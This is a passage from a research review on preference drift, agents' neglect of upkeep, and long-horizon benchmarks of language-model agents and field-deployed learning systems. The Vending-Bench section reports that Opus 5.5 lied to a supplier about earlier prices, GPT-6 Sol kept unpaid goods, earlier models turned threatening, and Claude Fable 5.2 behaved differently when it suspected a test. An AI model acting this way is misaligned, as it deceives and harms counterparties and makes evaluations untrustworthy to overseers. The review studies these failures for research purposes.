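best n ≈ cube root of (2s²/d²)

With s = 1 and d = 0.05, this is the cube root of 800, or about 9 labels. The typical error is then 0.42, compared with 1.0 for a single label and 2.5 for a window of 100. If the standard changes randomly rather than steadily, by about 0.05 per label, some of the changes cancel out and the best window is about 35 labels.

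More frequent labels reduce the error. If the drift of 0.05 happens over a week and the evaluator gives ten labels a week instead of one, the best window grows from 9 labels to about 43, which cover about four weeks instead of nine. The typical error falls to 0.19.

Another approach keeps all the labels but gives older ones less weight. In the same example, multiplying the weight by 0.8 for each step back in time gives almost exactly the same error as the nine-label window. According to Keswani and colleagues, non-stationary direct preference optimisation gives more weight to the latest choices when training language models directly on comparisons. They consider reweighting suitable when people have genuinely changed their minds and noise-tolerant methods suitable when answers are random, so choosing between them requires knowing why people's answers changed.

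Windows and discounts phase out all labels at the same rate, whatever the labels are about, which is a major problem for upkeep. If a building has one serious breakdown a year, a nine-week window will include it only about one sixth of the time. For the rest of the year, the agent will have no labels showing how much people dislike breakdowns, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

### Forgetting only what has changed

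Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose that an agent forget selectively. If a building's occupants start to mind noise but still want the same temperature, the agent should relearn their preferences about noise and keep what it knows about temperature.

PEARL chooses one of several options for a user, such as one of four chatbot answers, and sees a rating only for the option it chose. It represents each option as a list of features g and records what it has learned in a matrix:

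A = λI + sum of ggᵀ over all the options rated so far

Its uncertainty about an option is √(gᵀA⁻¹g), which shrinks as it collects ratings of similar options. Ordinarily this uncertainty never grows again, so the system can remain confident in a prediction that has become wrong. PEARL therefore compares each prediction error with that user's recent average error. If the new error is larger, PEARL increases its uncertainty about options with similar features:

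A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η × (error)² × ggᵀ

Here η is a small constant, and a cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its starting level. PEARL then tries uncertain options more often, particularly for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly. It would keep most of what it learned from occupants about last winter's breakdown, because no recent rating has contradicted it.

The main test used ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people. To simulate a change in preferences, the researchers reversed the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. With half of the users reversed, the average rewards were:

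| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No updating after the change | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Discounting by 0.99 per step | 0.581 |
| Updating, always choosing the predicted best | 0.601 |
| Discounting by 0.999 per step | 0.614 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best possible choice | 0.875 |

When no preferences changed, PEARL did about as well as always choosing the predicted best answer (0.681 against 0.684). A system that never updated scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random, when three quarters of the users changed.

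These results support updating more strongly than they support selective forgetting. The table shows results after ten passes through the same ratings. After one pass, PEARL was not significantly better than always choosing the predicted best. After five passes it was ahead of that method (0.574 against 0.556), but it led the version without selective forgetting by only 0.003. The researchers also tested a gradual change that stopped after the first three passes, which is the more realistic case for upkeep. Selective forgetting made almost no difference there, with PEARL finishing at 0.641 and the version without it at 0.639. The changes were artificial, and each choice affected only its own rating, so nothing could decay.

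Agents built on language models can also adapt in context, using recent corrections in the model's input instead of retraining. This is quick, and a person can read and edit the corrections. The amount of text the agent keeps acts as a window, with the same trade-off between noise and lag. A stored note such as "the tenants don't mind noise" can also keep shaping behaviour long after it stops being true.

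### Can standards drift forever?

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy didn't test preferences that keep changing at a constant rate, which they consider unrealistic because in practice preferences settle after a period of change. They are right that a standard can't move in one direction forever. On a scale from 0 to 1, a drift of 0.05 per label would cross the whole range in 20 labels.

But a standard can also move back and forth, or settle and then change again. Over ten years, a building may get new tenants, new managers and higher energy bills, and household users keep changing their settings even when nobody moves out. Levari and colleagues' findings suggest that people's standards can also shift whenever the agent's work gets better or worse, and this may never stop. For a task that runs for years, it seems safer to assume repeated change than a single transition.

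PEARL's own guarantee shows what repeated change would cost. Over T steps, the total loss is at most about

√(KT log T) + number of changes × cost of recovering from each one

where K is the number of options and both terms leave out constants. If preferences eventually settle, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, the second term grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee no longer promises that the average loss will disappear.

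Suppose the tenants' wishes change once a year and the agent needs ten ratings to catch up. If it gets one rating a week, it will be out of date for about ten weeks of every year, however long it has been running. Ten ratings a week would reduce that to about one week.

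## Benchmarks of language-model agents on upkeep

Most of the agents in these experiments started untrained and learned a single task. Most agents that people now use are language models, which are already trained, partly on people's preferences between single replies. If judging short stretches of behaviour favours neglect, these agents might neglect upkeep. Benchmarks can show whether they do, but finding out why is much harder.

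### Four small upkeep tasks

Pihlakas, who had argued for set-point rewards on safety grounds, later tested language models on tasks built around such rewards. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used four text-only tasks of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read the rules, the full history of its actions and rewards, and the current state, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

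In the sustainability task, the model harvests from a stock that regrows:

next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1, up to a limit of 20

The reward is the amount harvested, with a separate penalty for erratic harvesting. An agent that takes everything finds a stock of 1 at the next step and earns 1 per step from then on. If it first lets the stock grow to 20, it can take 5 per step indefinitely.

In the single-objective homeostasis task, a level changes by a random amount between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model can add to it but can't reduce it. Each unit added earns 1. Whenever the level is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses ten times the distance. The multi-objective version has two independent levels, each with a target of 100.

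The last task has two totals that can only grow, and the model divides up to ten units between them at each step. Returns diminish, because each total earns

reward = log₁.₀₁(new total / old total)

and a penalty increases as the totals move apart. In all four tasks, the model saw each kind of reward separately and never a combined score.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times with GPT-4o mini. Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. In the sustainability task, Haiku tended to harvest too much, which stunted regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock recover but then harvested too little. In one run, it ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at its limit, averaging 3 when it could have averaged 5.

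With two levels, models often began well but later drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was more than 220 too high. In another, it added increasing amounts, and the level finished nearly 11,000 above its target. On the second-to-last step it added 325 units, which brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. When a level is too high, the right response is to add nothing and wait. The models had done this with one level, so they were evidently capable of it.

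Performance showed a similar decline in the diminishing-returns task. In one run Haiku shared the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it put all ten into the same total. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. Haiku earned about 254 from harvesting over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even split. By the end it was also losing 460 per step to the imbalance penalty while gaining less than 1. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

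A ten-step benchmark would have missed most of this, as would an evaluator who watched only the start of a run. But BioBlue doesn't establish how common the slide is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate types of failure and deliberately reported no overall failure rates, although they published the logs. Ten runs would not have given precise rates anyway. If five out of ten fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Both models also date from 2024 and were small even then.

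### A year of running a vending machine

Newer models have had much longer tests. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, built Vending-Bench to see whether models stay coherent over long periods. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite the company's early vending work as showing that models lost coherence in long runs and could become threatening when things went badly.

In the successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

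The table combines the leaderboard with results that Andon Labs published on 24 September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. It leaves out some mid-ranked models.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
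| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. The estimate doesn't show how an actual person would do.

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Running a language model for a long time therefore doesn't inevitably cause the slide seen in BioBlue, where models mistakenly maximised one quantity. But Vending-Bench 2 wouldn't detect that slide, because its instructions make the final bank balance the only thing that counts.

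The year also has a known last day, which makes this a long episodic task with upkeep inside it. Neither stock left in the machine on that day nor a supplier's goodwill adds to the score. Some models treated suppliers as if goodwill had no value. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A business that intends to trade for decades has to maintain its reputation, which can decay slowly, and its balance after one year reflects that decay only if the decay has already cost it money.

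A long test also gives a model plenty of time to notice that it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had ranked twelfth. The model recalled details of the benchmark's own paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test as much as how well it would keep a real vending machine stocked.

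### Measuring decay in code

Code is convenient for studying decay because a computer can rerun the same tests after every change. The usual coding benchmarks instead give an agent one problem in a human-written codebase, check the answer and discard the result, so a brittle fix scores as well as a clean one.

In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents have to keep working on code they have already changed. The 100 tasks come from 68 real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims at a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) further on. One agent compares the current code with the target's tests and lists at most five urgent requirements. A second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

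After each round, the benchmark counts how many of the target's tests the code passes and converts the count into a score, a. If the code passes more tests than at the start, a is the share of the gap that the agent has closed. If it passes fewer, a is negative and gives the share of the original passes that have been lost. Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100. Code that passes 90 scores 0.5, while code that passes 60 scores −0.25. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

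EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …) / (γ + γ² + …), with γ at least 1

Unlike a discount factor, γ here gives later rounds more weight. If one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they tie at 0.5 with γ = 1. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.59.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. Within each provider, newer models always scored higher, and the Claude Opus models led throughout. When γ was raised to give later rounds more weight, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

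EvoScore can hide neglect, because an agent that repairs fifteen tests and breaks five scores the same as one that repairs ten and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore counted the tasks in which the agent never broke a passing test. Most models managed this in less than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed it in more than half. Breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. The researchers suspect that the easy requirements get done first. If so, the later rounds are harder anyway, and a rise in breakages needn't mean that the code has decayed.

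In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked at agents' code as well as its test results. They first published the benchmark in March 2026 and have since extended it to newer models. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program and extends it as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests. Each stage starts a fresh session, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only from the existing code.

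The first measure, structural erosion, concerns how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure, counts the independent paths through a function. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, and five functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

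Erosion increased over the course of 77 per cent of runs, and verbosity over 75.5 per cent. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source projects:

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
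| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The rates of increase are hard to compare because an agent's step adds a feature to a program built from scratch, while a step in the open-source data covers the changes between two sampled commits in a project that may be years old. The difference in erosion levels between agents' code and open-source code is more convincing, since erosion was about the same in hobby projects (0.33) as in the most popular ones (0.37).

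None of the 15 models completed any problem without a failed test. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 14.8 per cent of stages with every test passed, including those carried over from earlier stages. Instructions to avoid sloppy code lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, to 9.2 per cent. Such instructions mostly made the agents' code cleaner at the start but did not slow its decline afterwards. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its code improved between the first stage and the last.

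### The same task from two histories

Ugly code may still be easy to work on. To find out whether an agent's changes make later work harder, researchers have to separate the effect of the code's state from the difficulty of the next task. For the ventilation unit, the equivalent test would give a technician the same week's work twice, once on a unit that a careful caretaker had maintained and once on one that the agent had.

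Pan, Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, uses 100 sequences of three consecutive jobs from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third jobs twice, once starting from code in which the original developers did the earlier jobs and once from its own earlier work, with the same instructions and hidden tests. Five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

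Agents solved the new job 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model showed a loss. On the first job, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second job to 7.2 on the third.

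The gap widens to 14 points under a stricter standard, which requires the new job's tests and all the earlier tests to pass. The table divides the pairs by the condition of the code that the agent had left for itself:

| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
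| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The result in the middle row is partly true by definition, because an agent that inherits code that fails a test and doesn't fix it cannot meet the standard. But the agents' success rate on the new job itself was also 7.6 points lower when they started from such code. In one case, an agent wrote a faulty method for splitting text into lines, then found and reused it on the next job and failed for the same reason.

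When the inherited code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues conclude that coding agents mainly leave behind failed tests rather than code that is harder to work on. Many of these failures come from jobs the agent never managed to complete. The most successful combination solved only 53 per cent of first jobs, and in 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding job. The tests were also hidden, so nobody told the agent what was still broken. Its record therefore reflects inability and missing information as well as neglect.

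Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can pass its tests and still be harder for agents to maintain. They removed the contents of certain functions from a project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed all the tests the original passed, then asked the same agent to fix a problem in each version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent fixed fewer problems when it started from agent-written functions. The largest drop was 13.1 points. Across the 454 cases where the agent succeeded with only one version, that version was the human-written one 64 per cent of the time.

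Differences between the two studies might explain their disagreement. Patel and colleagues used older models (including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and some large professional projects, where the drops tended to be bigger. The typical project in SWE-Maintain has fewer than 2,000 lines, and the typical job changes 17 of them. The models may also have done better on the human versions because they had seen those projects in pretraining. Pan and colleagues point out that this would have made the agents' code look worse in their own study, yet clean agent code did as well as the developers'.

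Both studies looked for warning signs in the code and found that conventional measures such as complexity mostly failed to predict later trouble. Patel and colleagues found better warning signs in small differences in how the code checks its inputs and handles errors. These results weaken the case for treating erosion as a measure of harm, although neither study used the formula from SlopCodeBench or followed an agent beyond its third job. Both also used agents as the next maintainers, and people might find eroded code harder to read even if agents don't.

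One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows how slowly such harm can appear. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had fixed the outdated names once for the whole file, but the agent fixed them only in the places the job touched. Its code passed the tests for that job and the next. Later changes to the project relied on the developer's general fix, and on the third job 8 of 10 tests failed in code unrelated to the request. Even a long inspection after the first job would have missed the problem if it relied on the tests that existed then.

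### Training agents to leave code in good condition

Training could in principle reward agents for leaving code in good condition, if a benchmark can measure that condition. Current practice mostly rewards completing the immediate task. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using the results of a project's tests as the main reward for fixing reported problems, with other signals only in support.

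Some rewards also protect existing behaviour. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes tasks whose specifications list what must not change. The agent earns partial credit for each requirement it meets, but gets no reward at all if it breaks any protected behaviour. Given what Pan and colleagues found about inherited failures, this penalty targets the most damaging form of neglect. It can't prevent failures like the one in the scheduling program, where the agent broke nothing that anyone had yet tested.

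*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) introduces Gagar, a training method that compares an agent's successful attempts at a task with one another and gives more credit to the better ones. Training with Gagar improved pass rates on one benchmark and reduced the number of steps and the amount of text that agents needed. These results cover only the current task and don't show whether the next one becomes easier.

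People who use a codebase for months could supply the missing information, since they notice when an old change causes problems. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that developers of coding agents still use such feedback mostly passively, extracting it from old logs for later training.

None of these rewards depends on how later changes turn out. The most direct way to build one that does would be to give each finished piece of code to another agent with a new job and reward the first agent if the second succeeds, but the signal would be faint. Suppose the second agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one version of the code and 44.4 per cent with another. That difference of 5.6 percentage points is the average that Pan and colleagues measured, and it would reach twice its standard error only after about 630 follow-up jobs on each version. Training averages over many tasks, so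 it wouldn't need that many for each task, but every follow-up job is a complete agent run. The reward would also leave out any follow-up jobs that the designers didn't think to include.

### What could cause the neglect

Training on short clips could explain several of the failures in these benchmarks, but so could other causes. None of the benchmarks varied the training while holding everything else constant.

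Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses for the slide in BioBlue. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, because training to predict the next piece of text rewards continuing a pattern. It may fall back on maximisation when it is unsure. Training may have combined several goals by adding them, which often makes it best to pursue one goal and ignore the rest. Or a long, repetitive conversation may put the model in an unusual internal state. Only the third hypothesis directly concerns how developers combine rewards, including those learned from preferences. The first could apply to a model that had no preference training.

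BioBlue would allow an easy test of the first hypothesis, because the current state is enough to choose a good action in its tasks. The test would give the model only the rules and the current state. If the slide then stopped, the model's record of its own past actions would be a more likely cause than its training objective. If the slide continued, that would be evidence against copying.

Conversation length can't fully explain the results of the code benchmarks. SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain start a fresh session for each job, and the code still got worse from one job to the next. With fresh sessions, another possible cause is that the agent may have forgotten why it wrote the code as it did. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can consider at once,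 and whether a system keeps information between sessions. It adds a fourth source of variation, the software that runs the model's tools and stores its notes, which often limits an agent more than the model does.

In SWE-CI, results for models from the same provider tended to change in similar ways when later rounds counted for more. Chen, Xu and colleagues guess that this reflects each provider's training strategy. But providers also differ in their pretraining data and in how much they train on test results, so the pattern doesn't show that learned preferences are the cause.

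A controlled comparison would start with copies of one pretrained model and give them all the same basic training in following instructions and using tools, because a raw pretrained model would probably fail for uninteresting reasons. One copy would get no further training. A second would train on preferences about single replies or short stretches of work. A third would train on the same number of preference comparisons, but its evaluators would see what happened much later. A fourth would learn from test results instead of preferences. All four would then use the same software and start from the same states, and each would run with and without its history and with and without stored notes.

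The tasks would need both obvious and hard-to-see decay, and they should stop at a time the agent can't predict, so that it has no reason to let things deteriorate before the end. If short-sighted judgement causes neglect, the second copy should do worse than the first and third, with the largest difference where decay is slow. If copying past actions causes it, removing the history should help all the copies about equally.

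Such an experiment would also need many more runs than BioBlue had. Researchers would need about 80 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 20 per cent failure rate from a 40 per cent one. Comparing the pretrained and finished versions of an existing model would be much cheaper, but those versions usually differ in instruction training, training on test results and preference training, so any of the three could explain a difference in upkeep.

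## Observations of deployed systems that people correct over months

Learning thermostats, and a system in India that decides which new mothers a health worker should phone, have both served people for months or years. Unlike a benchmark that runs an agent through a simulated year, these systems affect people's lives. Those people correct the systems occasionally, and often not at all.

### How manual changes become a schedule

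Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, studied the Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Owners turn the temperature up or down whenever they like. After about a week, a feature called Auto-Schedule turns these changes into a temperature schedule, which it keeps revising as owners make more changes. Another feature, Auto-Away, switches to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor has detected nobody for about two hours.

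Each manual change is a preference comparison. Someone who raises the heating from 20°C to 22°C at seven on a Tuesday evening prefers 22°C at that moment. The device has to infer whether this applies to every evening, to Tuesdays, or only while a guest is staying, and the manufacturer did not publish its method for doing so.

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. At first people enjoyed using the device and checked its energy records, but most paid less attention to both once the schedule had settled. People are therefore likely to correct the device often when it is new and rarely later, when it needs corrections to detect that something has changed.

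One man was satisfied with his Nest thermostat in February but was thinking of removing it in August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the Nest added the lower setting to its schedule. Another man deleted some temporary settings the Nest had saved, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. A third suspected that he had disabled Auto-Away by telling the thermostat too often that he was at home. Months later he decided that it was in the wrong place to detect people.

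Some users began to manage what they taught the thermostat. One erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and from then on made no more than three changes a day. Another set the schedule by hand because he thought his family chose wasteful temperatures. A learner would have been wrong to treat these people's changes as a plain record of their comfort.

Yang and Newman name nine people, many with regular routines, who thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Most of the 23 participants couldn't tell whether it saved energy. The study shows how misunderstandings develop in a home, which a one-hour laboratory session couldn't do, but it doesn't show how common they are. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology. Eight of the ten diary households had owned their Nest for less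 than three weeks when the diaries began.

Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag a change as an exception, so that the device ignores it. They concede that people may not realise at the time that a change is exceptional.

### Field trials of 2025 and 2026

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) notes that predictions of personal comfort remain largely separate from the real-time control of heating and cooling. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found only 43 days of earlier published tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

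Researchers ran a reinforcement learning controller for a month in early 2025 in an occupied house in Indiana. It began by imitating a month of heating records, from which it learned a model of the house and a reward function that weighed temperature against energy use. It then updated both every day. They compared the controller with ordinary thermostat control and with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model that engineers have fitted in advance.

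| Measure | Ordinary control | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, allowing for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The occupants' stated preferences averaged 19.5°C, so much of the saving from reinforcement learning seems to have come from a colder house. The savings estimates are also imprecise: the 95 per cent interval for the 20.9 per cent figure is 2.6 to 38.3 per cent. The data for the other two columns come from the winter of 2022–23, two years earlier.

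Occupants could fill in a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times in the month. They sent the first report on the second day. The controller had started with almost no weight on temperature and let the house get cold before it adjusted. The other two reports came in mid-February, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time of day, so a controller that held their set point perfectly would have received the same two complaints.

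The trial can't show that learning the household's preferences produced the saving, because the controller saved energy despite problems with what it learned. During the month, the learned weight on the heat pump's energy use fell to zero, which the researchers could not explain, and sunshine came to have a cooling effect in the model of the house.

BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field study in a university building in Ottawa. The company's president co-wrote the study, which *Energy & Buildings* published in 2026. The system makes a small change to the set temperature and waits. If energy use falls and nobody touches the thermostat, it records a win, and if somebody overrides the change, it records a loss. Over time it favours the temperatures that win most often. One zone, whose occupants were comfortable at slightly lower winter temperatures, used up to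 12.7 per cent less energy. In another zone, the system provided more warmth because people preferred it.

*Data-Driven Estimation of Occupant Thermal Preferences from Air Conditioner Control Behavior* (2026) reports a trial of a related method in four homes. A neural network estimated each household's preferred temperature range from its air-conditioner logs, and the controller then cooled only to the top of that range. The homes used less energy than under manual control, and the occupants were about as satisfied.

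Both methods save energy by moving towards the limit of what people will accept. The Ottawa system finds that limit by waiting for complaints, so its results depend on why people don't complain.

### When nobody touches the thermostat

People may leave a thermostat alone because they are comfortable, because they have given up on it, or because they are out. The chance that a change in temperature prompts a correction is

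P(correction) = P(someone is present) × P(uncomfortable, if present) × P(acts, if uncomfortable)

and the thermostat's log shows only the product. Suppose 10 per cent of changes prompt a correction. The room might always have been occupied, with people uncomfortable a tenth of the time and always quick to act. Or it might have been empty half the time, with people uncomfortable on 40 per cent of the other occasions and acting on only half of those. If these people then lose patience with the thermostat and act half as often, corrections fall to 5 per cent. A system that counts silence as a win would take this as a reason to make the room colder still.

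The Nest study includes examples of people who left a thermostat uncorrected because they had given up on it or because they were out. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of adjusting it. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to switch on while they were out. One woman discovered the fault only after several days, in the hottest week of the year.

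Even people who will object to a change take time to correct it. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* analysed 27,764 thermostats and found that a correction of 2°F comes after about 30 minutes on average. Ten minutes without a correction after a small change is therefore very weak evidence that people accept it. Corrections are also too rare in most homes to model each household separately. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data* recommends grouping households, but keeping each group large enough to provide sufficient data. Grouping helps to predict when people will act, although two households with the same record may have different reasons for not correcting the thermostat.

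The corrections also need interpreting. ASHRAE's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* stresses that people use overrides in many different ways. SlashGear's *You Might Be Making The Smart Thermostat In Your Home Less Efficient* quotes research in which many households given smart thermostats seemed to use schedules and overrides more for comfort than to save energy. An agent responsible for both comfort and energy savings can't learn from overrides alone how people weigh the two.

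A lack of corrections is hardest to interpret when a system changes slowly. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that shifts the learned schedule over several weeks to use 5 to 10 per cent less heating and cooling on average. Users can reverse the changes at any time. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A* reports that in Massachusetts in the winter of 2015, set temperatures fell by an average of 1.3°F over three weeks, and 54 per cent of eligible thermostats completed the process. Temperature records look the same whether these homes had been warmer than anyone needed, people failed to notice the change, or they got used to it. In the last case, the thermostat had changed the standard by which people judged it.

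An occupancy sensor would give the first factor in the formula. Asking a random sample of people whether they were comfortable, including people who never touch the thermostat, would give the second. Division would then give the third. BrainBox AI objects that people tire of surveys, but sampling doesn't require asking everyone every day.

### Phone calls that keep mothers listening

Women can lose interest in Armman's recorded health messages over months. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that about 22 per cent of them drop out within the first three months. A restless bandit algorithm chooses which of the remaining women the staff should phone.

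The system earns a reward for a woman each week only if she plays a message for more than 30 seconds. Missing feedback therefore counts as failure, whereas it counts as success for the Ottawa thermostats. It is just as ambiguous here, because a woman who plays no messages may have lost interest, or she may share a phone or have no signal.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of the system on 23,003 women, divided at random into three nearly equal groups. In one group, staff called only women who requested a call. In each of the other two, staff made an average of 225 additional calls a week, in order of enrolment in one group and to women chosen by the algorithm in the other. The callers didn't know which group a woman belonged to.

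For each week, the researchers counted how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up these weekly counts. The total was 32.0 per cent lower with the algorithm's calls than with no additional calls (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrolment reduced it by only 5.2 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.740). The algorithm's total was 28.3 per cent lower than that of the enrolment-order group (p = 0.098). The trial is therefore better evidence that the algorithm's calls helped than that they worked better than calling in order of enrolment.

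The algorithm's group gained 622 weeks of listening from about 1,575 calls, or roughly 0.4 weeks per call. The calls reached only a fifth of the group, so the gain averaged 0.08 weeks per woman.

The field data also show why a myopic scheduler, which considers only the next week's listening, would be risky. About 48 per cent of the women in the trial were of a type that, after a week without listening, had less than a 20 per cent chance of resuming the next week unless somebody called. Mate and colleagues simulated a population that mixed such women with others who tend to resume unprompted. A myopic scheduler did worse there than one that chose women at random.

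### Separating the parts of the system

The 2021 trial tested the historical data, the method of predicting each woman's response, the reward, and the rule for ranking women all together. *Decisions and Deployment* describes a later trial that varied only how the prediction model was trained. It assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks under the same ranking rule. The model for one group was trained to predict women's listening as accurately as possible, while the model for the other was trained to make predictions that would lead to good choices of whom to call, which is called decision-focused learning. Compared with no calls, losses of listening fell by 10 per cent with the model trained for accuracy and by 31 per cent with the decision-focused one.

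Few deployments provide such direct evidence about one part of a learning rule. The trial also shows that the result of a single field study can carry over poorly. In 2021, a system that predicted first and ranked afterwards cut losses by 32 per cent while calling about 3 per cent of its group each week. In this trial, the same general approach cut losses by 10 per cent while calling 10 per cent of its group each week. The women and the prediction model were both different, and either could explain the change.

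Retraining makes attribution even harder. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that the model in a January 2022 field test was trained on data from the 2021 trial, and a May 2022 test used data from January. So some of the evidence about the effect of a call came from women an earlier version of the system had selected.

Armman began using the system in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. This deployment is far longer than any experiment with live human feedback described so far, but the controlled trials each covered only a few weeks of calls. The years of use show that an organisation with few staff can run such a system, but not whether a call made in the third year prevented as much loss as one made in the first.

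Armman wants women to listen because listening is supposed to improve their health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) followed three cohorts totalling 34,453 registered women and, months later, surveyed some of those the algorithm had selected. Listening rose by 3.6 per cent among selected women in the intervention group and fell by 8.5 per cent among women in the control group whom the algorithm would have selected.

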